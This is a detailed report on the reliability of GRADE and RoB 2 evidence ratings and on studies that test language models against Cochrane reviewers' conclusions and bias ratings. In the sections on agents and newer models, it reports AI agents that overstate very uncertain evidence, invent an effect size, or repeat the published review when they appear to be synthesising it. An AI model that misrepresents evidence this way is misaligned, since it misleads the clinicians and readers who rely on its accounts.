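Training probably explains some of the remaining difference, since Hartling's raters had read the guidance but had no formal training in GRADE. The material also differed, as Mustafa and colleagues' raters worked on quantitative syntheses, while Hartling's also had to judge unpooled outcomes and many non-randomised studies.

More importantly, agreement on the single-rater scale rose from below 0.2 for first impressions to about 0.5 when the same people rated the same outcomes with GRADE. Some of that gain may come from having longer to think, because the GRADE rating always came second. Several of GRADE's developers also took part in the study.

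More detailed instructions help with some judgements but not others. Meader, King and colleagues (2014) broke GRADE into specific questions in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, and had pairs of reviewers answer them for 29 meta-analyses. Agreement was almost perfect on every question about imprecision, but the checklist did not explicitly ask how large an effect would matter to patients, which was one of the main difficulties for Hartling's raters. Agreement was below chance on whether the patients and treatments matched the review's question.

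### Agreement on risk of bias

Agreement can be even lower on RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for judging bias in individual trials. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which four raters assessed outcomes from 70 trials, and their agreement was only 0.16.

Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, tested whether raters agree more when they have instructions written for their particular review. Four raters first assessed five trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis and got an overall kappa of −0.15, slightly worse than chance. They then wrote instructions for answering RoB 2's questions in that review. The initial assessments and the writing took about 40 hours. With the instructions, kappa was 0.11 on the first five trials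 and 0.42 on the other 11. Only the first five were rated both with and without the instructions, so the 0.42 may partly reflect practice or easier trials.

Instructions like these can raise agreement within a team without bringing different teams closer together. D'Souza and colleagues reviewed remote therapies for alcohol and drug use, where people who drop out of a trial have often relapsed. They therefore decided that a trial could be at low risk of bias if its researchers counted missing patients as relapsed, but would be at high risk if they used multiple imputation, which estimates missing outcomes from the available data. This rule is reasonable for addiction, but D'Souza and colleagues stress that no general rule exists. Another team could follow a different rule, agree among themselves just as well, and rate the same trials differently.

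Published ratings also contain plain mistakes. D'Souza and colleagues cite a survey of 267 non-Cochrane reviews, 82% of which wrongly gave one RoB 2 rating to a whole study instead of rating each outcome. A model that applied the tool correctly would therefore sometimes disagree with those reviews.

### Do highly rated results hold up?

Accuracy is harder to test than agreement because nobody knows a treatment's true effect. Gartlehner and colleagues instead tested whether an estimate stays about the same as new trials appear. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane's reviewers had rated high, each with more than eight trials, and reconstructed earlier stages, such as the first four trials alone. This gave 160 sets of evidence. Two reviewers who did not know the final result graded each set. Gartlehner and colleagues called an estimate stable if its statistical significance matched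 that of the final Cochrane estimate and its size was similar.

Producers and users of reviews who were surveyed expected at least 86% of high-certainty estimates to be stable, but only 71% to 76% were, depending on how similar the sizes had to be to count as stable. They expected no more than a third of very low-certainty estimates to be stable, but 54% were, even on the strictest definition.

Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated a C index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen stable estimate has a higher grade than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. The index was 0.56 to 0.58, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

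These results are weaker evidence against GRADE than they look. Only 17 sets of evidence received a high grade, so the results would have met the experts' expectation if two or three more estimates had been stable. The sample also included only questions that eventually had high-certainty evidence. This excluded questions on which early results collapsed and the evidence stayed poor, which made low-graded evidence look more stable. The final estimates also included the early trials, so each early result was partly compared with itself.

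*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) avoided the selection problem by following 150 Cochrane reviews that were later updated with new data.

| Original certainty | Reviews | Same direction and significance after update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

Results with a high rating were unlikely to change, but the three lower ratings did not reliably rank results by how likely they were to change. High-rated results are stable partly because reviewers give that rating only to precise estimates, and a new trial barely moves an estimate that already rests on a lot of data. A stable estimate can still be wrong if every new trial repeats the same flaw.

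Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) asked whether effects shrink or grow when a review update changes the certainty rating (*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*). They found no average shift, whether the rating went up or down, and concluded that appraisal methods urgently need refinement. However, reviewers often lower a rating because an estimate is imprecise, and imprecise estimates can err in either direction, so there is little reason to expect an average shift. The data also could not rule out a large shift, since the confidence interval for ratings that went down ran from effects less than half as large to effects more than twice as large, on the odds ratio scale.

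### Do flawed trials exaggerate benefits?

A more direct test is to compare flawed and sound trials of the same treatment. Researchers usually express the difference as a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio compares odds where a risk ratio compares risks, and the two are nearly equal when the outcome is uncommon.

**ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio in flawed trials ÷ odds ratio in sound trials**

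When an odds ratio below 1 means benefit, a ratio of 0.90 means that flawed trials make the treatment look about 10% better.

*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) compared trials' risk-of-bias assessments with their results, using 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 41 broadly similar studies.

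| Flaw | Savović and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate randomisation sequence | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Staff could foresee the next assignment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lack of blinding, all outcomes | 0.87 | – |
| Unblinded assessors, subjective outcomes | – | 0.69 |
| Unblinded patients, outcomes they report themselves | – | 0.36 |

Both teams found that poor randomisation modestly exaggerates benefits. Savović and colleagues may have underestimated the problem because they relied on Cochrane reviewers' existing ratings, and misclassified trials make the "flawed" and "sound" groups more alike. They also counted "unclear" ratings as flawed. For the randomisation sequence, 50% of all trials were rated unclear and only 3% high risk, so the 0.91 mostly reflects trials that didn't explain their method. They may also have overstated the effect of the randomisation sequence, because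 flaws tend to occur together. After they adjusted for the other flaws, the figure moved to 0.95 and the data were compatible with no effect.

Studies of blinding disagree. Wang and colleagues have high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes, and moderate certainty that unblinded patients do. But *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) found no evidence of an average difference between blinded and unblinded trials. It suggested that blinding might matter less than people think, but also that imprecision or other differences between the trials could have hidden its effect. Some of the studies that Wang and colleagues combined avoid differences between trials by comparing blinded and unblinded groups within the same trial, which is a reason to take the large estimates for subjective outcomes seriously. Those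 estimates don't apply to an outcome such as death.

The average bias across trials is a poor guide to the bias in any one trial. The unblinded heart failure trial in the previous section had a risk ratio of 0.50, against 0.81 for the blinded trials. If lack of blinding exaggerated its result by the average 13% that Savović and colleagues found, the corrected risk ratio would be about 0.57. Chance could plausibly explain the remaining gap (a P value of about 0.10), but so could an unusually large bias, and we cannot tell which from the data.

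### Does the method constrain belief?

In *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?* (2011), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that reviewers must make so many decisions about which studies to include, how to judge their quality and how to combine them that their biases can influence the result. If competent people can follow the method and reach different conclusions, he argues, the method fails to constrain what they should believe. He has a similar objection to evidence hierarchies, which rank studies by design, with randomised trials or meta-analyses of them at the top.

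In 1999, Jüni and colleagues used 25 quality scales to divide the same 17 trials comparing two blood thinners into better and worse ones. With six of the scales, the newer drug was clearly superior only in the worse trials, and with seven others it was superior only in the better trials. A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have concluded that the newer drug was clearly superior or that it wasn't, depending on the scale.

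In *Medical Nihilism* (2018), Stegenga argues from this flexibility that a favourable result should barely raise confidence in a treatment. If researchers can usually find a way to produce such a result, they will often do so even when the treatment doesn't work, so a favourable result has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Bennett Holman defends meta-analysis against Stegenga in *In Defense of Meta-Analysis* (2019). Given the evidence above, I think the best reply is that constraint is a matter of degree.

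Mustafa and colleagues' raters still disagreed when they used GRADE, but much less than when they relied on impressions. Stegenga prefers an older tradition, associated with the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, in which experts consider many kinds of evidence together. That approach leaves even more to individual judgement.

Many of the choices also make little difference. In the heart failure example, every way of pooling the trials and handling the unblinded one gave a risk ratio between 0.75 and 0.81, although the choices had more effect on how confident the reviewers could be. Because reviewers state their choices, a critic can repeat the analysis with different ones. Jüni and colleagues did this, and their findings helped persuade reviewers to judge specific flaws instead of adding up quality scores.

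Stegenga's objection is strongest when most of the evidence is flawed, as in the azithromycin review.

### What a model's disagreement can prove

A single mismatch between a model's GRADE rating and the published review's is only weak evidence that the model is guessing. Hartling's raters disagreed on 42% of overall ratings for the rotator cuff review, while a model that picked one of the four levels at random would disagree 75% of the time. One mismatch therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.8, which would raise the probability that the model is guessing from 50% to only 64%. Mismatches on dozens of separate reviews would be much stronger evidence, especially if the model disagreed more often than a second human rater did.

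Reviewers' inconsistency also limits how well any model can score. If a single rater's reliability is 0.5 and the errors are random, even a perfect judge's ratings would correlate at only about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5) with that rater's. A model that matched one review team almost perfectly might have learned the team's habits or seen the published ratings during training. Comparing the model with several independent raters would reduce this problem but would not reveal errors that all the raters share.

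Some disagreements with the reviewers are stronger evidence of model error than others. If a model rates evidence "low" and the reviewers rate it "very low", the mismatch is weak evidence of which is more accurate, since results rated "low" were not more stable than those rated "very low". Contradicting the direction of a high-certainty result is more serious, because such results rarely change. The clearest errors are those anyone can check against the studies, such as misreading a confidence interval or treating an observational study as randomised. These would count against the model even if its final answer matched the review.

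## Do models reach the reviewers' conclusions when given the same studies?

The best language models of 2024 and 2025 reached the same conclusion as Cochrane's reviewers about three times in five when given the same studies. This figure comes from MedEvidence, the test behind the CPR example. Polzak and colleagues presented the test at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

Earlier researchers used models to write summaries of the evidence, which experts then had to check by hand. Wallace and colleagues did this in 2021 with trials from Cochrane reviews, and O'Doherty and colleagues in 2024 for 45 reviews. In 2023, Shaib and colleagues found that GPT-3 struggled to combine findings from several documents. MedEvidence replaces the summary with a multiple-choice question, which a computer can mark.

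### The questions and the scores

Polzak and colleagues started from 6,709 Cochrane publications and kept reviews that included at most 12 studies, all with at least an abstract on PubMed. Three annotators turned findings from 100 of these reviews into 284 questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. When the reviewers had pooled several studies, the annotators kept the question only if studies with at least 75% of the weight reported usable numbers in the text shown to the model.

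The annotators took the correct answer from the reviewers' wording.

| What the reviewers wrote | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| "X increases Y", or "X may increase Y" | Higher |
| "X reduces Y", or "X may reduce Y" | Lower |
| "No difference", or "no significant difference" | No difference |
| They analysed the data but were too uncertain to conclude anything | Uncertain effect |
| No study had enough data to analyse | Insufficient data |

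Of the 25 models, DeepSeek V3 did best, with GPT-4.1 close behind.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% |
| Always answering "no difference" | about 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.4% |
| Three clinicians, 20 questions each | 65% to 75% |

The clinicians had no connection to the project. They worked from the same texts as the models, spent about ten minutes on each question and averaged 72%. Their lead over the models is uncertain because a score of 75% on 20 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 91%, and because Polzak and colleagues compared that score with the models' scores on the whole set, not on those 20 questions.

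The clinicians' mistakes are more informative than their average score. At least one clinician got each question right, whereas the full set contains 53 questions that no model got right. Those 53 are nearly a fifth of the set, so a random 20 questions would almost certainly include some of them. Three people who guess differently will sometimes get a question right by luck, but two dozen models had more chances to do so and still failed. The models probably share weaknesses that the clinicians don't.

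Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". For example, one question compared two ways of managing fluids during surgery. GPT-4.1 listed trials with major complication rates of 5% against 15% and 2% against 8%, noted that none of the differences was significant, and answered "no difference". Only one model agreed with the reviewers, who judged the effect uncertain because the trials were flawed, imprecise and only indirectly relevant.

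DeepSeek R1 made the opposite mistake with two trials of donepezil, a dementia drug, in people with multiple sclerosis. Clinicians saw more cognitive improvement with the drug in both trials, with P values of 0.036 and 0.097. R1 called the results conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". But both trials favored the drug, and combining them with equal weight gives a P value of about 0.008. The reviewers pooled the trials and found a significant benefit.

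### Two trials of early HIV treatment

One question is whether people with HIV and a cryptococcal (fungal) infection are more likely to develop immune reconstitution inflammatory syndrome (IRIS) if they start HIV drugs early. HIV drugs let the immune system recover, but in IRIS the recovering immune system reacts so strongly to the infection that the patient gets worse.

The model received two trials. One found no significant difference in the risk of IRIS, and the other found a significantly higher risk with early treatment. The model answered "higher". The reviewers answered "uncertain effect" because there were very few cases of IRIS, the confidence intervals were wide, and the people diagnosing IRIS knew which treatment each patient had. They added that the diagnosis can be very subjective.

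Some invented numbers show how much those doubts can matter. Suppose a trial would find a significant excess of IRIS 60% of the time if early treatment really raised the risk. If early treatment made no difference and the diagnoses were sound, chance would produce such an excess only 2.5% of the time. One trial that finds the excess and one that doesn't would then have a combined likelihood ratio of

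**(0.60 ÷ 0.025) × (0.40 ÷ 0.975) ≈ 9.8**

which raises a 50% belief in the higher risk to about 91%. Now suppose that doctors expect IRIS after early treatment and so diagnose it more readily. If that alone would produce a significant excess 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is

**(0.60 ÷ 0.30) × (0.40 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 1.1**

and belief rises only to about 53%. On these numbers, the same pair of results strongly supports "higher" if the diagnoses were sound and supports almost nothing if they weren't. The model's rationale mentioned only which result was significant.

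### What did not help

Within a model family, accuracy rose substantially between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and much less after that. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not reliably more accurate. DeepSeek R1 scored below V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. But a version of Llama 3.3 trained to imitate R1 scored 58%, compared with 49% for the ordinary version.

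Further training on medical material (medical fine-tuning) usually lowered accuracy. This is weak evidence about how well those models weigh studies, because several of them could process only short inputs or often failed to follow the required answer format, and Polzak and colleagues marked any badly formatted answer as wrong. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 70B got 60% of questions right when all the sources were abstracts and 3% when all were full papers. On abstract-only questions, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 38.5%, compared with 26.9% for the general model it was built from.

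Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model it was a Cochrane review author. For each study, the model had to describe the design and population, assign a level of evidence from a table, summarise the findings and suggest an answer. It then answered the question from these summaries. The prompt helped the five weakest models, but V3's score fell by nearly 20 percentage points. Models still did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain.

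This was a limited test of whether evidence grades help. The table ranks studies mainly by design, but MedEvidence's sources are randomised trials, so most would get similar grades. The table also leaves out unblinded assessors and missing patients. Asking for an answer from each study may encourage the model to count those answers, and the summaries can omit numbers it would need to pool the results.

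Providing three worked examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 45% to 63% but lowered V3's from 62% to 58%. Maverick's gain suggests that it had partly misunderstood the task.

### How much does disagreement between studies explain?

DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every source agreed with the review and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models, unlike human experts, struggle to evaluate evidence critically and to stay sceptical of results.

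The comparison is partly circular. Polzak and colleagues decided whether a source agreed with the review by having V3 answer the question from that source alone and checking its answer against the review's. For a question with only one source, saying that the source agrees therefore means little more than that V3 answers correctly. The other models also did worse as agreement fell, but they may misread the same papers that V3 misreads.

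Two clinicians checked these labels by answering 50 questions each from a single source, and matched V3's labels 74% of the time. If half the sources agree with the reviews, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so the kappa would be about 0.48.

The 41% is also a better result than it seems, because a model that adopted the answer it drew from one of the studies, or from most of them, would get almost none of these questions right. Either V3 sometimes combines studies to reach an answer that none of them gives alone, as reviewers do when they pool results, or many of the labels are wrong.

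Disagreement between studies can't be the whole problem, because models did no better with only one study. No model reached 60% on single-source questions. None gave the reviewers' answer to a question about a trial of methylphenidate, a stimulant, for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in patients on the drug but not in those on placebo, and V3 concluded that the drug reduces fatigue. The reviewers compared the improvements in the two groups directly and found no difference. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other can easily be almost the same size.

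These single-study errors are failures to appraise a result, and pooling would not fix them. In the donepezil error, R1 had the right results but failed to combine them. MedEvidence's overall score doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

### Memory, missing text and the meaning of "uncertain"

The Cochrane reviews were public when the models were trained, so some correct answers could have come from memory. Polzak and colleagues tested this by asking five models the questions without any studies. Accuracy fell to between 12% and 43%. V3 scored 32%, about what it would have got by always answering "no difference".

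As a stronger check, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took the 203 MedEvidence questions with a definite answer and replaced the treatment's name with a made-up word, such as "blirbex", in both the question and the trials. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave much the same answers as before. A model recalling the review should have done worse without the treatment's name, unless it recognised the trials from other details. Most of the correct answers therefore seem to come from reading the studies.

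Mo and colleagues observe that previous tests, including a 2024 study by DeYoung and colleagues of whether summarisation models synthesise their sources, had given models valid evidence. In one of their own tests, Mo and colleagues used the names of household objects and poisons, so that trials reported good results for bowling balls or mustard gas. The models mostly still followed the trials. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little. Compared with the original questions, the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points in every model. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) found something similar with 81 meta-analyses. Every model they tested turned false evidence into a coherent but false conclusion.

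If a model rarely flags a problem with a trial of mustard gas, there is little reason to expect it to flag a subtler flaw, such as an unblinded assessor, without being prompted. The two mistakes are different, though, because a model might treat an absurd treatment like the bowling ball as a puzzle and accept its premise.

Missing text may explain some of the models' failures, since the reviewers could read the full papers. MedEvidence includes the full text of only 114 of its 329 articles, and abstracts often omit how researchers assigned patients or measured outcomes. When Polzak and colleagues compared full papers with abstracts alone, the best models usually did modestly better with the full papers. DeepSeek R1, for example, gained 4.8 points. Weaker models often did worse, probably because they handle long inputs badly.

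In at least one case, having the full text didn't help. A trial in schools compared daily covid-19 tests with ten days' isolation for pupils and staff who had been near a case. The reviewers were uncertain about the effect on infections because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. V3 mentioned neither problem and answered "no difference". It also quoted the result for infections with symptoms, although the question asked about all infections. Every other model got this question wrong too.

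The answer key is also debatable. "Uncertain" is a reviewer's judgement, and trained reviewers often disagree about certainty, as the previous section showed. MedEvidence makes this worse by sorting degrees of certainty into separate categories. If the reviewers wrote that a drug "may" reduce deaths, the correct answer is "lower", but if they were slightly less confident, it could be "uncertain effect".

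Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" is a bigger problem. Some of MedEvidence's "no difference" answers may rest on confidence intervals too wide to rule out an important effect, so "uncertain effect" could be the better answer. Since models confuse these two categories, some of their apparent errors may come from inconsistencies in how reviewers write.

That can't explain everything, because a noisy answer key should produce errors in both directions, and the models almost always erred by being too definite. V3 also showed that a model can recognize weak evidence. Given a trial of 87 premature babies with only two cases of a bowel disease, it cited the small numbers and answered "uncertain effect", making it the only model to match the reviewers.

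### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of MedEvidence with the leading models of 2026, so evidence about progress comes from related tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang, 2025) tested GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini. Accuracy was around 90% on structured guideline recommendations but 60% to 70% on questions from systematic reviews and narrative guidelines, with similar patterns in both models.

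Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, set a harder task. Their models and research agents had to find the studies themselves and write a paragraph, which another model then split into separate facts and compared with a Cochrane review. The score combines precision, which depends on how many of the written facts the review supports or contradicts, with recall, the share of the reviewers' concluding facts that the paragraph covers:

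**precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted)**

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Suppose a paragraph contains ten facts and covers half of the reviewers' facts. The review supports six of the ten and contradicts one. The paragraph's precision is 0.54, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.52. An answer can therefore get a low F1 because it is incomplete or because it is false.

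Jung and colleagues first tested eight systems on 268 recent reviews. The best, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 when it could find the Cochrane review and 0.337 when a filter hid it, so much of its apparent skill at synthesis came from finding the published review. With the reviews hidden, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, a real improvement on GPT-5.1's 0.300, but the reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95 by the same method.

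Most of the failures occurred after the search. Jung and colleagues read 20 agent logs and found synthesis errors in 18 but search or source-selection errors in only six. The synthesis errors included overstating evidence that the reviewers considered very uncertain and inventing an effect size.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) reports better results on the narrower question of an effect's direction. Four agents built on open-weight (downloadable) models searched for answers to 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. When the agents were allowed to find the review itself, they got the direction wrong in only 3% to 7% of attempts. But they found the review in more than 80% of attempts and retrieved only about 5% of the studies it cited, so they were mostly repeating the reviewers' conclusion.

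Answers from agents that never found the review are closer to a test of synthesis. They got the direction right 80% of the time, well above the best MedEvidence score. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Gumus used a model as the judge and accepted several phrasings for some answers, and the agents could read other people's meta-analyses.

Even agents that had read the Cochrane review stated its conclusion too strongly in 18% of answers. They often named the right level of certainty but left out the "may" or "probably" that it called for. This is a milder form of the problem in MedEvidence, since readers can still find the rating further down the answer.

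### Automating the whole review

Another approach is to have models do the laborious parts of a review while a statistical formula pools the results. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes one such system, otto-SR, which screens articles, extracts data and assesses risk of bias. According to the UBC Wiki, it uses GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, for extraction.

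| Task | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible articles correctly kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible articles correctly rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

GPT-4.1 helped outperform people at screening but matched only 60% of the reviewers' conclusions in MedEvidence. The tasks require different abilities. A screener checks one article at a time against written criteria, whereas a model in MedEvidence must appraise several studies and combine their findings without being told how.

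The developers then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the additional studies may have been newer. In the new meta-analyses, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference abstract with the same title as the paper, reports that the system processed all 12 reviews in two days. The developers estimate that this work would take people about 12 years.

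Two human reviewers checked every discrepancy, and otto-SR's developers based the new meta-analyses on the checked data. This is a sensible way to use the system, but the final results don't show what it would have concluded alone. Outsiders also need to be able to see such checks, but Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that published reports on these tools rarely describe safeguards that a reader could verify.

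Pooling by formula would have prevented the donepezil error, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether each trial was significant. It would not have prevented the IRIS error, because even if a system extracts the number of IRIS cases correctly from both trials, the formula will still count doubtful diagnoses as cases, and the pooled estimate will be biased. To reach the reviewers' conclusion, the system would also have to identify that unblinded doctors made the diagnoses and rate the evidence as less certain for that reason.

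## Can models rate risk of bias and certainty of evidence?

Rating risk of bias includes spotting flaws such as the unblinded IRIS diagnoses, while rating certainty includes trusting a result less because of them. Researchers have tested language models many times on rating risk of bias, but the clearest results on rating certainty come from ordinary software that applies fixed rules.

### Early tests on risk of bias

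*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 2's RoB 2 ratings of 100 trials with those in Cochrane reviews. The prompt gave RoB 2's instructions without naming the tool, to make it harder for the model to recall published ratings. The overall ratings matched for 41% of trials, with a kappa of 0.22. This is poor agreement, but four human raters in the study that D'Souza and colleagues cite reached only 0.16.

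Claude 2 was usually too lenient. In 18 cases, it and Cochrane's reviewers gave a domain opposite ratings, and in 16 of those Claude 2 chose "low risk" while the reviewers chose "high risk". Eisele-Metzger and colleagues checked all 18 against the trial reports. They agreed with Cochrane's reviewers in six cases, preferred the middle rating in 12 and never agreed with Claude 2.

In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) took one trial from each of 75 Cochrane reviews that had used RoB 1, the tool's older version. They gave the model only the methods section of each trial report. They had tested several prompts on 25 other trials and chose a short one, because longer prompts built from Cochrane's guidance produced ratings that agreed less well with the reviewers' ratings.

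| | Model: low | Model: unclear | Model: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers: low** | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **Reviewers: unclear** | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Reviewers: high** | 12 | 13 | 28 |

The ratings matched for 38 trials (51%), and kappa was again 0.22. Raw agreement is misleading here because a program that always answered "high" would have matched the reviewers on 71% of the trials.

The model's "high" ratings were much more informative than its "low" ones. Reviewers had given a high rating to 28 of the 30 trials that the model rated high, but also to 12 of the 24 that it rated low. A "high" from the model multiplied the odds of a "high" from the reviewers by about 5.8 (the likelihood ratio), while a "low" multiplied them by about 0.4. This is probably partly because the model was given only the methods sections, which can show that a trial was unblinded but usually not how many patients dropped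 out.

The model's ratings for the randomisation domain alone matched the reviewers' for 79% of trials, with a kappa of 0.54. Rose and colleagues think this domain is easier because raters can judge it more objectively. They also say the model might have memorised the published ratings.

### Easy and hard domains

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RoB 2 in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, running it twice on each of 40 trials. The second domain of RoB 2, deviations from the intended treatment, has two versions. Reviewers use one to study the effect of assigning people to a treatment, whether or not they adhere to it, and the other to study the effect of adhering to it. They used 20 trials for each version, and compared the model's ratings with those in the Cochrane reviews and with new ratings by three reviewers.

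For the assignment version, the model's overall rating matched Cochrane's 57.5% of the time and the fresh reviewers' 65% of the time. Answering "some concerns" every time would have matched them 60% and 75% of the time, respectively.

Ratings of individual domains show more about what the model can do. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 rate 50 trials from 50 meta-analyses. A human panel rated the same trials without seeing the original reviewers' ratings, so the model's difficulties can be compared with people's.

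| RoB 2 domain | Claude 3.5 matches fresh reviewers | Kappa, o3 and panel | Kappa, original reviewers and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 85% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Deviations from treatment | 65% (assignment), 55% (adherence) | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Missing outcome data | 84% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 76% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Selective reporting | 94% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Overall | 65% (assignment), 70% (adherence) | 0.23 | 0.36 |

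With only 50 trials, the kappas are imprecise, and small differences between the last two columns mean little.

**Randomisation** is fairly easy to rate because a trial report often describes the procedure in a sentence or two. Claude 3.5 still made odd mistakes. In one case, it correctly extracted a statement that a psychologist had generated the list with Excel's random-number function, then answered that the report gave no information. Some disagreements arose when Cochrane reviewers assumed that a trial had concealed its assignments properly because an experienced team ran it, although the report didn't mention concealment.

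**Deviations from the intended treatment** are the hardest to rate. When doctors and patients know who is getting which treatment, the rater has to judge whether this changed anyone's care and, if so, whether the change could have affected the result. Trial reports seldom include enough detail to decide. In several unblinded trials, Cochrane's reviewers thought such changes unlikely and rated the risk of bias low, while Claude 2 rated it "some concerns".

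For **missing data**, Claude 3.5 sometimes misread how many people had entered or finished a trial, so it calculated the wrong percentage and carried the error into later questions. For **measurement**, the rater must work out who assessed the outcome. If patients score their own pain, they are the assessors, so blinding the nurse who collects the forms doesn't help. Claude 3.5 confused patient-reported outcomes with outcomes that someone else assessed. People find this domain hard too, since Gandhi's panel and the original reviewers barely agreed on it.

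**Selective reporting** ratings depend on which documents the rater has. A rater has to compare the paper with its protocol or registration to find out whether researchers dropped an unfavourable outcome. Claude 3.5 matched the fresh reviewers 94% of the time, but both used only the main article. It matched Cochrane's reviewers, who could consult other documents, 74% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also found that the model didn't reliably follow RoB 2's rules for combining answers. It answered 83% of the signalling questions correctly, but often gave a domain rating that didn't follow from its own answers, usually "some concerns". When they used a spreadsheet to apply the rules to those answers, agreement with the fresh reviewers in the adherence trials rose from 55% to 95% for the deviations domain and from 70% to 90% for the overall rating. Both sets of reviewers had rated all 20 of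 these trials "high" overall, so the gain in the overall rating mostly shows that the spreadsheet corrected the model's tendency to avoid "high" ratings. In the assignment trials, where the ratings varied, overall agreement with the fresh reviewers stayed at 65%.

### Newer models

Models from 2025 have tended to be too strict. In Gandhi's study, o3 rated 34% of trials at high risk of bias, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers. It rated seven trials "high" that the original reviewers had rated "low", and never did the reverse. But the panel was also stricter than the original reviewers, so some of o3's extra "high" ratings may have been justified.

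*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test. Four models, including o3 and DeepSeek V3, assessed 100 trials that reviewers had rated with RoB 1 and another 100 rated with RoB 2. Kappa was 0.27 to 0.39 for RoB 1 but only 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2. The models failed to retrieve publicly available protocols, even when they were instructed to and had found the registration number.

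To see how much the missing protocols mattered, Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the reviewers' rating for selective reporting wherever no protocol was available, then recalculated the overall ratings. The kappa for o3 stayed at about 0.05, so its disagreement with the reviewers came mainly from how severely it judged the other domains.

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. GPT-5's overall RoB 2 rating matched the reviewers' for 91% of 97 trials, with a kappa of 0.78. However, all 97 trials came from one Cochrane review of programmes to prevent mental disorders, so the model had to match only one team's standards. GPT-3.5, a far weaker model, matched 74% of the ratings, which suggests the ratings were unusually easy to predict.

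Liang and colleagues also checked the reasons GPT-5 gave. For each answer, a search program found the five most relevant passages in the trial report, and a second run of GPT-5 judged whether they supported the answer and its explanation. It judged that they did for only 64% of answers. If that figure is right, a reviewer who accepted GPT-5's ratings because they were usually correct would also accept many reasons the report doesn't support.

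The 64% probably understates how well the trial reports support GPT-5's answers. The share of supported answers rose as Liang and colleagues supplied more passages, so the search was missing some relevant text. Some correct answers are also hard to support with a quotation, such as the answer that a report gives no information about concealment. Passages chosen by people would make a better test. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides material for one, with answers to 8,954 RoB 2 questions about 521 trials in children and 1,202 supporting passages. However, the team produced some of these annotations with a model's help.

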